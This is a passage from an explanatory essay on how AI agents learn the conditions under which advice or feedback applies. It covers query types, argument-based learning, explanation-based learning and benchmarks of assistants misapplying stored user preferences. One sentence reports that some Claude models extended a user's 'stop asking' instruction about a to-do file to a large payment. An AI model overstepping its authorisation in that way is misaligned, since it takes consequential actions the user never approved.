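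A feature query can narrow down a condition far more than a label query. Suppose the car's agent allows any set of sensor patterns as a possible condition, so that it starts with 2²⁵⁵ candidates. A verdict on one scene halves that number. But if the adviser says that the rear sensor never matters, any two patterns that differ only in that sensor must get the same verdict, which cuts the candidates to 2¹²⁷. If the agent asks about all eight sensors and learns that only two matter, only four combinations of readings remain. The original advice has already settled one of them, and three label queries settle the others. Eleven correct answers therefore identify any condition that depends on two sensors, including the "or" rule that the eight altered scenes did not reveal.

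People seem to prefer feature queries when they are learning. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, 12 people watched two recordings of each of four tasks, such as building a "sandwich" out of coloured circles. They could ask the experimenter anything about how to do each task, and had to ask at least three questions about each. Each person asked about 41 questions in roughly 25 minutes. Of these questions, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries.

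In most of the feature queries, learners asked the experimenter to confirm or reject whether a feature mattered (28%), had to have a certain value (35%) or could have a certain value (27%). Only 10% of the queries were open-ended, such as how far to lower a block. Human learners, then, rarely ask anything like "when does this hold?" These learners could ask specific questions because they already had ideas about which features might matter. A robot without such ideas would have to work through many more features.

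In the second experiment, 18 people taught three pouring and seasoning skills to Simon, a humanoid robot, and answered two questions about each:

| Type of query | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer | People who rated it smartest | People who rated it easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 13 | 5 |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was statistically significant, but the differences in ease were not. People answer label queries quickly, but the robot takes a long time to ask them because it has to carry out the movement first. Asking and answering together take about 17 seconds for either a label or a feature query and 31 for a demonstration query. Some people needed to hear a feature query again, and excluding those cases, feature queries took 4.1 seconds to answer on average.

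Cakmak and Thomaz scripted the questions in advance and always used the same type of query with the same skill. Simon did not learn from the answers, so the experiment can't show which type teaches a robot the most. It does show how a condition can get lost even when the robot asks. Most people answered with a plain yes or no, partly because some doubted that the robot would understand anything longer. One participant told the robot just "yes" and later explained in the questionnaire that this would work only with a full box of cereal.

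### A reason, a counterexample and a better reason

A learner can get more from an answer by asking for a reason and testing it on other cases. *Argument based machine learning* (Možina, Žabkar and Bratko, 2007) presents a method in which an expert gives reasons for some of the examples a program learns from. Suppose a bank has given credit to Mrs Brown, who is rich and blond. The rules "approve if blond" and "approve if rich" both fit her case. If the expert adds that she received credit because she is rich, any rule the program uses to explain her case must mention wealth. The program can add requirements to that rule if other examples require them. A reason is therefore only part of the condition, and the expert vouches for it only in the case at hand.

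An earlier experiment shows why good results alone don't establish that a condition is right. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) used 2,400 invented applications for a fictional benefit so they could compare the learned rules with the true ones. Pensioners could claim the benefit for visiting a spouse in hospital if they met six requirements. One was to have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years. Each record contained 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones.

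The program first learned six rules from 70% of the records, without any reasons from an expert, and classified 99% of the remaining records correctly. But it had learned neither rule about the distance to the hospital and only one of the ten pairs of missed years, and it had wrongly learned a rule against applicants over 89. It then repeatedly picked the training record that it misclassified most often, got an expert's reason for the decision, and learned again. After seven reasons, it had dropped the mistaken age rule and learned both distance rules, with slightly inaccurate thresholds, and it classified 719 of 720 test records correctly.

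Even then, the program had learned only two of the ten contribution pairs exactly. It also never learned that men qualify at 65 and women at 60, because every man between those ages in the training data also failed for some other reason. The program had no misclassified records left to ask about. A learner that questions the expert only about its errors won't correct a wrong condition as long as that condition fits its data.

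Možina, Guid and colleagues (2008) turned the method into a real dialogue in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, where they introduced the use of counterexamples. It goes as follows:

1. The program finds a case that it gets badly wrong and asks the expert why the correct verdict is what it is.
2. The expert gives a reason. If the reason involves something that the data don't record, a programmer adds it as a new feature.
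3. The program learns again and looks for a counterexample. This is a case with the opposite verdict to which the program now applies the expert's reason, and which it gets more wrong than before.
4. The program shows the expert both cases and asks why their verdicts differ. The expert adds the difference to the original reason, and the program returns to step 3 until it finds no more counterexamples.

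They tried this on the "bad bishop", a chess term for a bishop that its own side's pawns hem in. Two strong players judged the bishop in 200 positions from real games, and the program learned from half of them. It started with about 100 features from an existing chess program and reached 72% accuracy on the other half.

The program's first counterexample was a bishop that the players had judged not bad. They explained that the pawns did not seriously restrict its movement, and the researchers added a feature for this. The program then found a bishop that could also move freely but the players had judged bad. The players said that in the second position more of the bishop's own pawns stood on squares of its colour, some of them in the centre. With that added to the reason, the program found no further counterexamples. The resulting rule required the bishop to have at least four squares available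 and a score of no more than 32 for badly placed pawns. It covered 39 of the 100 training positions, all correctly.

The players said only "high" and "low", and the program found the numbers 4 and 32 itself. This is a neat solution to the trouble people have putting numbers on words like "near" and "fast".

After eight hard cases, seven reasons and five new features, accuracy on the test positions had risen to 95%. Some of that improvement came from the new features, since three other learning methods also did better with them, but the method that also used the reasons did better than all three. The players had not been able in practice to define a bad bishop by hand, but they could supply most of the definition one case at a time. However, both players co-wrote the study, and the test had only 100 positions.

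Dialogue did not always succeed. When the players were asked why one blocked-in bishop was bad and another was not, they answered that the second bishop and its queen could together threaten the enemy king. The answer was good, but turning it into features would have been practically impossible, so the program dropped the question and offered a different counterexample.

The car might find a counterexample in its own records. If the adviser says the reason for "turn right" is the obstacle on the left, the car can search for a past state in which there was an obstacle on the left but the adviser recommended something else. It could then ask the adviser about the corridor before driving into the wall. A new agent has no such records, so it would have to make up scenes for the first few pieces of advice, as in the eight questions above.

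Counterexamples correct over-application by making a reason narrower. Experts can also give reasons that are too narrow, which leads to under-application. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, reports that this happened in almost every application of the method. One expert, explaining why a student's program was correct, listed many patterns in the code, and a lot of them proved redundant. Možina proposes that the learner also show the expert a similar case that lacks one of the stated reasons and ask whether the argument still holds. He had not yet used this step, so the evidence for the method mainly concerns over-application.

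Možina also reports having found no good way to catch cases that the learner gets right for an unacceptable reason, because the expert is consulted only about those it gets wrong. With ripple-down rules, PEIRS's pathologist could add rules without a programmer, but Možina assumes that a knowledge engineer will mediate between the expert and the learner, because some of the steps are hard to automate.

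### "Put red blocks on blue blocks"

An agent may also have to learn the words the adviser uses to state the condition. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built an agent that starts with no colour words. It has to stack ten blocks in one tower that follows rules it doesn't know. Whenever it places a block that makes a correct tower impossible, the teacher corrects it, for example with "No, put red blocks on blue blocks".

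This sentence leaves out part of the condition, namely whether a red block or a blue block triggers the recommendation. It could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, though other blocks may sit on blue ones too. Or it could mean that every blue block must have a red one on it, though red blocks may also go elsewhere.

The agent uses the mistake to work out which rule the teacher meant. If the teacher points at the tower, the top two blocks must break the rule. Either the upper block is red and the lower one isn't blue, which breaks the first rule, or the lower one is blue and the upper one isn't red, which breaks the second. An agent that could recognise the colours would immediately know which rule applied.

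Since the agent can't yet recognise the colours, it reasons about them and the rule together. Suppose it is 90% sure that the lower block is blue, has no idea whether the upper one is red (50%), and considers the two rules equally likely. The first explanation has a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the second has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. These are the only two possibilities, so after this one correction the agent is 90% confident that the teacher meant the second rule. It also lowers its estimate that the upper block is red from 50% to 10%, which helps it learn the word "red".

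Appelgren and Lascarides tested the agent with a simulated teacher on four sets of rules, with 50 towers for each, and counted the actions that the teacher had to correct. On all four sets, their agent needed fewer corrections than one that used only the teacher's "no" and pointing, and on most sets it eventually made almost no mistakes. The agent without language reached that level only on the simplest set, which had a single rule. By then it had accumulated 25 rules about nameless colour groups, whereas the agent with language had the one correct rule, in a form that a person could read and check. Language helped more when three rules all mentioned red than when they had no colour in common.

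The simulated teacher never made a mistake, corrected the agent at exactly the right moments and followed a strategy that the agent knew in advance. A human teacher who spoke one block too late would make this agent very confident in a wrong conclusion. The agent also waits for corrections and never asks questions. Oddly, the agent without language comes closer to asking, because when it can't tell which of two rules applies, it deliberately breaks one to see whether the teacher objects. This does little harm with toy blocks, but a car could hardly test a rule about walls this way safely.

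### Clarifying a request or an instruction

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words but still ask about the wrong thing. An agent could be excellent at asking about the present request ("Shall I delete this file?") and never ask how broadly an instruction applies in the future ("Should I stop confirming all deletions, or only those of old to-do files?").

In the coding chores that Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues set, asking for confirmation was sensible for the chore itself but did not settle how far the user's "stop asking" applied. A test that scored only whether the agent asked when it should have, or whether it completed the chore correctly afterwards, would have given these models credit and missed the later harm.

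To test the second kind of question, researchers would need to check the agent's behaviour on later tasks, because a higher score on the first task alone would not show that the answer helped with others. The prompts that Stephan and colleagues devised would be a good starting point. An agent told "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" could ask about a near-scope case, such as a message to the boss's assistant or a team email that the boss will also read. The researchers could then measure whether the answer improved the agent's behaviour on other near-scope prompts without making it ignore the instruction in emails to the boss.

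### Interruptions, leading questions and wrong answers

In an experiment reported in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), people preferred a robot that took an active part in learning to one that learned passively. They thought the robot was more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions.

*Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* describes earlier findings that constant questions from a robot make the interaction undesirable, and Cakmak and Thomaz note that teachers sometimes ignore questions they consider bad. One remedy is to let the teacher decide when to take questions. The robot Simon waited until its teacher said "Do you have any questions?" This suits questions about future reach, most of which can wait until the car has parked, but the teacher may not invite them before the agent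 next misapplies the advice. Whether a particular question is worth the adviser's time has to be calculated separately.

A leading question can do more damage than a badly timed one. If an agent asks "I should always turn right here, shouldn't I?", the adviser is likely to agree, and an agent that takes the agreement at face value has only had its own guess repeated back to it. Cakmak and Thomaz see some value in phrasing that reveals what the robot expects, since it lets the teacher notice a misunderstanding. They also recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes" and "possibly". This would have given the participant with the cereal box a chance to mention the condition. Other researchers have tried to make people's answers more accurate by including context or the robot's uncertainty in the question.

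Asking "why?" avoids suggesting an answer, but it can still pressure the expert. In Možina's version of the dialogue, the expert sees the learner's explanation for its wrong verdict and has to give at least one reason that isn't in it. An expert with nothing to add might invent a reason. The method does allow the expert to decline, and the learner then moves on to another case.

Wrong answers are the greatest danger to a scheme that halves the candidates with each question, because a single one permanently eliminates the true condition. If each of eight answers is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all eight are right is only 66%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 94%, but would take 24 questions. That figure also assumes that mistakes are independent, whereas an adviser who has misunderstood the picture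 will probably give the same wrong answer all three times.

In argument-based learning, when the expert's reason for one case contradicts the verdict on another, the learner shows the expert both cases and asks for an explanation. Sometimes the verdict turns out to be wrong. In a study of patients with tremors, a physician who was asked to justify a diagnosis realised that the original assessment had overlooked some strong symptoms and changed the diagnosis, which neither a form nor a similarity measure would have prompted.

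In the benefits experiment, Možina and colleagues also tested the method on data with errors. They replaced the decisions in 20% of the training records with random ones, about half of which would have been right by chance. Accuracy was 92% with reasons attached to the same seven records and 89% without them. But they kept those seven records and their reasons free of errors. The method must use the expert's reasons, so a wrong reason would force a wrong condition into the rules, and only a counterexample in the data could reveal it.

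## Deriving the condition from what the agent already knows

The learner in the chess study had to take the players' reasons on trust because it didn't know why a hemmed-in bishop is a weakness. An agent that understands why advice works may not need to be told the reason. A pupil who hears "turn right" as the car drifts towards a parked van knows that the turn will avoid the van, and won't make the same turn into a wall. On this view, an agent can work out the condition from the advice and ordinary knowledge about driving.

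### A proof that turning right avoids a collision

Explanation-based learning, which researchers developed in the 1980s, turns this idea into a procedure. It needs one example and a domain theory, which is a set of rules describing how the world behaves. The agent then does the following:

1. It uses the domain theory to prove that the advised action leads from the present situation to the goal.
2. It notes which facts about the situation the proof used.
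3. It stores a rule that recommends the action whenever those facts hold, and drops every other detail of the example.

Suppose the simulated car is moving at 2 metres per second, its left sensor detects something, the other seven detect nothing, and the adviser says "turn right". The car's domain theory has three rules:

- A car with an object close on one side will hit it unless the car turns away.
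- Turning right moves the car away from objects on its left and towards objects on its right.
- Turning towards a clear side causes no collision.

The proof is short. There is an obstacle on the left, so the car will hit it if it carries on. Turning right moves the car away from the obstacle, and the right side is clear, so the turn causes no new collision. The proof uses two facts, "obstacle left" and "right side clear", so the condition includes both, although the adviser mentioned neither. It leaves out the other six readings and the speed because the proof doesn't use them. The resulting rule covers 64 sensor patterns at nine speeds, or 576 states, and the car learned it from a single remark. Reaching the same condition by asking about one sensor at a time would have taken eight questions.

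The condition the agent derives depends on what it sets out to prove. If it only had to prove that the car gets through the next moment without a collision, a clear right side would be enough, and "obstacle left" would drop out of the condition as well. The car would turn right in all 128 patterns where its right side is clear, including those with nothing to avoid. To get the correct condition, the agent has to prove that the turn prevents a collision that would otherwise happen.

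Somebody also has to supply the domain theory. The car in Bignold and colleagues' experiment has no information about where its sensors sit, so it could not construct this proof. But unlike similarity weights, a theory can be reused. The same rules, with one more for turning left, would yield the condition for "turn left". If the adviser later said "turn right" because of something at the close left-front sensor, a second proof could add a second rule. Together, the two rules would express an "or", which no single conjunction can express.

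### Red blocks and heavy objects

Huffman and Laird illustrate the approach with a robot that has to block open an office door. The robot asks how, and the instructor tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. A robot that memorised this would look for a red block every time. But the block holds the door through friction with the floor, which depends on weight, so the robot should learn to pick up any object that weighs more than, say, five pounds. The correct condition is therefore broader than the instructor's words, because it allows any colour and shape, but also narrower, because it requires a minimum weight that the instructor didn't mention.

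Their program, Instructo-Soar, took instructions in English for a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons, a light and an electromagnet. It started with simple actions, such as moving to a table or closing the hand, and knowledge of some of their effects. In one lesson, the instructor taught it to pick up a red block by telling it to move to the yellow table, move its arm above the block, lower the arm, close the hand and raise the arm.

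The program can't prove anything the first time because it has no definition yet of what "pick up" should achieve, so it stores the steps instead. When the instructor says that the task is finished, the program provisionally sets the goal to everything that has changed: the robot is at a table, it holds the block, and the block and gripper are in the air. The instructor can correct this goal, for example by saying that the robot need not be at the yellow table.

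Once the program has the goal, it simulates the remembered steps and tries to prove that each one helps to reach the goal. From "move to the yellow table" it learned to go to whichever table holds the object, provided that the object is small, the gripper is open and the robot is not already at that table. The learned rule drops the table's colour and adds the requirements about size and the gripper, which come from the program's knowledge of what its gripper can hold.

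Huffman and Laird call this situated explanation because each proof starts from the situation the instruction is about. That is usually the present situation, but it can also be a hypothetical one. If the program is told "if the blue block is metal, then pick up the magnet" and the block is not metal, it constructs a hypothetical state in which the block is metal. Similarly, when told "to turn on the light, push the red button," it sets a hypothetical goal of turning on the light.

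### What to do when the proof fails

Instructo-Soar often lacks knowledge that a proof needs. It then chooses among four responses based on the kind of instruction and where the instruction comes in the conversation.

The program can wait, as it does while learning to pick up a block, since the instructor will presumably finish the lesson. It can also guess the missing knowledge. When the instructor told it to push the red button to turn on the light, the program had no information that the button affected the light. But an instruction of the form "to do X, do Y" suggests that Y produces X. Earlier research had found this to be true of 95% of such instructions. So the program proposed that pushing a button turns on a light on the same table if the light is off. This rule omitted the button's colour, so the instructor had to add that the button must be red.

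A third response is to ask. After "never grasp green blocks", the program simulates grasping one, finds nothing wrong with the result, and asks why. If the instructor says only "trust me", it learns to avoid holding green blocks. If the instructor says that green blocks are explosive, the program can finish the proof, because it already knows that touching explosives is dangerous. Its new rule covers explosive objects and doesn't mention color. When it later hears that blue blocks are explosive, it avoids those too, without another prohibition.

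The last resort is to abandon the proof and guess the condition directly. Huffman and Laird tested this by removing the program's knowledge that closing the hand around a block means holding it. The program could then not explain the steps for picking up a block, so it fell back on two rough heuristics. One of these adds to the condition any short chain of relations between the objects in the action and the objects in the goal, such as the block being on the table. The resulting rule for moving to the table applied only to blocks, although the robot can pick up other small objects, and it applied to blocks of every size, although the gripper can hold only small ones. Without the instructor's correction, the rule would therefore have caused both under-application and over-application.

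This is the most informative result in the work, because it shows what the domain theory contributes. The overall figures mainly measure Instructo-Soar's range, and don't show how often the conditions it derived were right. Huffman and Laird listed 11 requirements for an agent that people can teach flexibly, and judged that the program met seven of them fully or in part. It handled 18 kinds of instruction, 17 of them in a single scenario of 100 instructions, and formed about 4,700 internal rules during that scenario.

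### A kitchen robot

Mohan and Laird (2014), in *Learning Goal-Oriented Hierarchical Tasks from Situated Interactive Instruction*, extended the approach with Rosie, an agent that controls a robot arm. The arm moves foam blocks around a tabletop that stands in for a kitchen, with a pantry, a stove, a table and a garbage area.

When the instructor says "store the red cylinder", Rosie first asks for the goal, and the instructor answers that the cylinder should be in the pantry and the pantry should be closed. Rosie can then search for a solution by simulating its actions up to a set number of steps ahead, and it asks what to do next only if the search fails. After finishing the task, it replays the episode in simulation to work out why each instructed step helped. Two of the rules it learns have conditions that the instructor never stated. One is to close the pantry when the object is inside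 and the pantry is open. The other allows Rosie to put the object in the pantry only if the pantry is open and the object isn't already there.

Mohan and Laird present this full review after one execution as an advance on Instructo-Soar. Huffman and Laird had already tried a similar strategy, but found that it held up the robot's work and let small errors in the domain theory accumulate. They instead had the robot explain one step each time it repeated the task, which avoided both problems but needed one repetition per step.

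Rosie's proofs determine which facts matter, but not which objects can stand in for one another. To decide that, Rosie assumes that anything the command names can vary and that everything else is fixed. From "store the red cylinder" it learns to store any object, but always in the pantry, because the command did not name a place. Mohan and Laird acknowledge that this assumption is aggressive. In their example, "store the eggs" and "store the rice" may call for different places, a distinction that Rosie can't learn.

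Rosie learned seven tasks, including cooking, serving and stacking. To test how far its knowledge extended, Mohan and Laird gave it randomly chosen commands from randomly chosen starting states. For "place", which has 128 possible combinations of object, relation and location, it needed only one interaction per episode after the first six episodes. When they let it search further ahead while learning to store objects, it asked fewer questions but spent more time computing. When it searched four steps ahead, it found the solution without asking for any actions.

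They ran most of these experiments in simulation and confirmed a sample on the real arm. The setting also suits the method unusually well, because there are few actions, their effects are known, and the instructor is assumed to make no mistakes.

### Expectations learned from text

Nobody has written a domain theory of bosses, emails and emojis, and writing one would be a huge job. Language models have learned what to expect of such things from enormous amounts of text. Given "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", a model can produce plausible examples of where the instruction applies without a formal proof.

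In 2024, Stephan and colleagues used this ability to train a model on one sentence of feedback at a time. Their method, C3PO, works like this:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request where the feedback might apply.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts and near-scope ones, which only resemble them. Out-of-scope prompts come from an existing collection.
3. The model that is to learn the feedback answers all the prompts as it normally would. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
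4. Training makes the revised answers more likely on in-scope prompts and preserves the original answers on the rest.

The quantity that training minimises has three parts:

*L* = *L*_prefer(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_keep(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_keep(near-scope).

Write π for the model during training, π₀ for the model before training, *x* for a prompt, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ for the revised and original answers. For each in-scope prompt, the first part is

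−log σ( log[π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − log[π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)] ),

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This falls as the revised answer gains probability relative to the original one. The other two parts are −log π(*y*|*x*) for the model's original answer *y*, so they grow if that answer becomes less likely. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training resists change outside the scope.

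Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table below, a higher in-scope score means the model followed the feedback better than before, and a higher out-of-scope score means its behaviour changed more where it should have stayed the same. The out-of-scope score averages over near-scope and unrelated prompts.

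| Method | In scope (higher is better) | Out of scope (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Training on in-scope preferences only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO reduces over-application by 30%, but their table shows a larger drop, from 0.503 to 0.150, which is about 35 points on their scale, or 70% of the starting value. C3PO also lowered the in-scope score by 17%. Having the model first reason about whether the feedback applied was less successful, because it reduced appropriate and inappropriate use by similar proportions. The third row shows how much C3PO depends on its examples of where the feedback does not apply, which advisers tend to leave out.

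But GPT-4 determined which prompts were in scope for both training and testing, and it also scored most of the answers. A good result therefore shows that the small model learned the condition as GPT-4 applied it. The experiment didn't test whether the person who gave the feedback would have counted the same prompts as in scope.

An error of this kind would also persist, because C3PO uses feedback to change the model's weights. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, classify verbal feedback by when it takes effect. Feedback that changes the weights affects every later interaction, whereas feedback that only guides the model's reasoning affects a single episode unless the agent stores it. C3PO also leaves no written condition that a user could inspect.

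### Assistants that apply preferences in the wrong place

Most assistants store what users tell them and put it into the prompt, leaving the model to judge when it applies. Several 2026 studies measure how well models make this judgment. They mainly test preferences and personal facts, which are less explicit than advice, but the errors are the same.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Their test, RPEval, presents a stored preference together with a request. The model has to decide whether to ignore the preference, offer suggestions based on it alongside general ones, or let it determine the whole answer. These are the shares of correct decisions:

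| | Should ignore | Should use alongside others | Should determine the answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so three of the four models did worse than chance when they should have ignored the preference. They did so even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. When the researchers supplied three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, GPT-5 never ignored them all, while people did so in 75% of cases.

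Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 fit this pattern, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst, so the results don't establish a general trend. Some of these decisions are also debatable, as the human score of 0.86 indicates.

A second benchmark compares assistants with and without a memory. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built 1,700 test questions from the long conversation histories of 20 users. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and three Qwen3 models, each with no memory and with four memory systems. One part of the test uses questions that have nothing to do with the user's stored interests, so the answers should contain no personal references. These are scores out of 100 for four of the models, where a higher score means fewer unnecessary references:

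| Model | No memory | Plain retrieval | Mem0 | MemU | MEMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | 32.5 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 73.0 | 32.2 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 70.9 | 38.3 | 26.9 | 33.7 |

Models without a memory scored almost perfectly because they had nothing to misuse. Among the memory systems, plain retrieval, which looks up past text, harmed performance least. The more elaborate systems, some of which build summaries of the user, did much more harm. Yet on a separate test of recall with GPT-4o-mini, MEMOS answered 78% of questions correctly and plain retrieval 49%. A system can therefore be much better at remembering what a user said and still make the model worse at judging when it matters.

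Two faults seem to combine here. The memory systems return records even when none is relevant, and the models then give those records more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering and compressing the retrieved records, which helped only partly and often made useful personalisation worse.

A test of over-application alone would reward an assistant that ignored everything its user had said. *BenchPreS* (2026) therefore reports both a misapplication rate, which is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied, and an appropriate application rate, which is the share of suitable ones that it applied. Telling models to apply preferences only where appropriate reduced misapplication but did not eliminate it, and slightly lowered the appropriate application rate. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) likewise tests for both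 excessive personalisation and the ability to personalise at all. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for the harm more directly, using cases where information from one area of a user's life leaks into another or makes the model agree with the user when it shouldn't.

The models in RPEval and OP-Bench all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but some newer Claude models still applied "stop asking", an instruction about a to-do file, to a large payment.

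### Reasoning about how the user would have asked

RP-Reasoner, the remedy proposed by Feng, Gan and colleagues, tests whether a user who wanted the preference applied would have worded the request this way, rather than whether the preference is related to the request. If a user who likes rhythmic music wanted it now, they would probably have asked for something with a beat, so a request for sleep audio suggests that the preference doesn't apply.

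Formally, let *i* be a possible intention, *q* the request and *m* the stored preferences. Then

*P*(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ *P*(*q* | *i*, *m*) × *P*(*i* | *m*).

The first factor on the right is how likely a user with that intention is to make this request, and the second is how likely the user is to have that intention, given their preferences. RP-Reasoner uses ranks in place of these probabilities. It has a language model judge how close the actual request is to the one each intention would have produced, and rank the intentions accordingly. It then ranks them by how plausible they are given the preferences, adds the two ranks, and picks the intention with the lowest total.

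On RPEval cases with several preferences, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in only 24% of cases, though the best alternative in the same set of results managed just 6.7%. On failures collected from a large commercial assistant, it got 73% of cases entirely right, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt and 13% for a prompt that reminded the model to check whether each preference applied. Feng, Gan and colleagues don't explain why the reminder lowered the score so much, but the result is a reason not to rely on such instructions.

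### Valid proofs of the wrong condition

All of these methods depend on the agent's model of the world, and the agent can detect only some of the gaps in that model. If the car's theory did not include the effect of turning right, the proof would fail, and the agent would know that it had to ask or guess. But suppose that above 4 metres per second a turn of five degrees is too slight to clear the obstacle. None of the car's three rules includes speed, so the proof succeeds at every speed. The stored condition is wrong in 128 of its 576 states, and the agent has no reason to doubt it.

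Instructo-Soar faces this danger because it asks the instructor to confirm most of its guesses but not what it has proved. Huffman and Laird report that small errors in a domain theory can add up over a long simulation, usually making the proof fail but occasionally letting it succeed by mistake. The program also can't recover from incorrect knowledge. An instructor who has said "never grasp red blocks" can't later add that those with safety signs are fine. Ripple-down rules handle this kind of correction easily.

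A language model gives no warning comparable to a failed proof. GPT-4 will sort prompts into in-scope and near-scope for any piece of feedback, even when it hasn't understood the reason for the feedback. Suppose the user banned emojis because the boss's old email program displays them as empty boxes. The ban should cover a team email that the boss will read, but not a chat message to the boss on another program. A model that assumes the usual reason, formality, might wrongly allow emojis in the team email and ban them in the chat message.

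The same can happen with a perfect domain theory. If the adviser told the car to turn right because the destination was in that direction, the proof about avoiding the obstacle is still valid. The agent has found a good reason for turning right, but not the adviser's, and it will turn right at obstacles on roads where the adviser wanted it to go straight.

One reply is that advisers can state their purpose briefly. "Green blocks are explosive" took the instructor four words, and several of the *Mario* players gave reasons without being asked. From a stated purpose the agent can learn what to prove, which it can't get from its knowledge of the world. The adviser can also check the derived condition, at least when it is a short rule such as "obstacle left and right side clear". A user could similarly look through a sample of C3PO's generated prompts and move any that GPT-4 had put in the wrong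 group. Stephan and colleagues designed C3PO to need no such supervision, so they didn't test whether it would help.

Another reply is to learn about advisers as well as the world. RP-Reasoner does this by reasoning about how people word requests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collects users' judgements of answers that use their stored information in different ways, and learns from them how memory should shape a response. It therefore doesn't assume one fixed idea of when personalisation is welcome. But a pattern that holds across many users may still be wrong for the user with the old email program.

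Defenders of the approach can also point out that the alternative to an imperfect model is usually no model. The car that ignores speed would still use its advice correctly in 448 states after hearing two words, whereas an agent that stored the exact state would use it in only one. When Huffman and Laird recognised that their program couldn't correct itself, they still favoured deriving conditions. They described a successor that draws reasonable inferences without asking for confirmation and revises an overly broad rule when an action doesn't have the expected effect.

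## Whether the agent's own results can repair a wrong condition

The successor that Huffman and Laird described would narrow an overly broad rule after seeing it fail. If agents can generally do this, a rough condition is good enough to start with. The agent can act on the condition and learn from its rewards where the condition is wrong, so nobody has to ask the adviser exactly when the advice applies. If agents can't do this, the condition has to be right before the agent first uses the advice.

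The optimistic view, found in the summary of an American research grant reproduced by the awards database Grantome, is that advice need not be "completely correct or fully explicit". The learner also learns from its environment's feedback, though slowly.

An agent can often manage without being certain which advice is wrong. After it has used "turn right" ten times, the ten results are evidence about where that advice fails. Bignold and colleagues are less hopeful, and let all advice lapse because the agent lacks that certainty.

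### Three failures in ten uses

Suppose the simulated car has stored the advice "if the left sensor detects something, turn right". It has followed this advice ten times and crashed three times. It can give the advice less weight in every state, or narrow the condition to exclude the states where the advice fails.

The better repair depends on whether the failures have something in common. We can measure this with entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). With three failures in ten, the uncertainty about whether a use will fail is

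−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits.

If the right sensor detected something in all three failures and in none of the seven successes, splitting the ten uses on that sensor's reading removes all 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The agent should then add "and the right sensor detects nothing" to the condition.

Speed might be much less informative. Suppose the car was going faster than 3 metres per second in five of the ten uses, including two of the failures. Splitting on speed then removes only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty. If no feature does better than that, any narrower condition would be a guess, and the agent should trust the advice less.

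Narrowing the rule is the better repair when it is possible. If the next ten occasions are like the last ten, the narrowed rule keeps all seven good turns and avoids all three crashes. An agent that instead follows the old rule half as often avoids only half the crashes and loses half the good turns.

However, a feature can match the failures by chance. A sensor with random readings would perfectly separate three failures from seven successes once in 512 times. With seven such sensors to choose from (the left one is always on when the rule applies), the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 1.4%. With 1,000 such features, it is 86%. Narrowing the condition too early is also risky, because after one failure in four uses, the chance that at least one of seven random sensors fits perfectly is 61%.

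Failures that match no feature the agent can observe may still have a cause. In Bignold and colleagues' driving task, each episode starts at a random position and speed. Some starts make a crash unavoidable, which is no reason to distrust the advice. A crash that depends on the distance to the wall does give a reason, because the car cannot measure distance and so cannot exclude the dangerous cases.

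This kind of repair also works mainly when the agent applies advice too broadly. If the stored condition is too narrow, the agent doesn't use the advice in the states it wrongly excludes, so it finds out whether the advised action works there only if it tries that action for another reason. The car in the driving experiment chose a random action on only 1% of steps, so with five actions, it randomly turned right about once in 500 steps. If the turn worked, the car would learn that turning right is good in that state, but not that the old advice should have covered it.

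### Letting all advice fade

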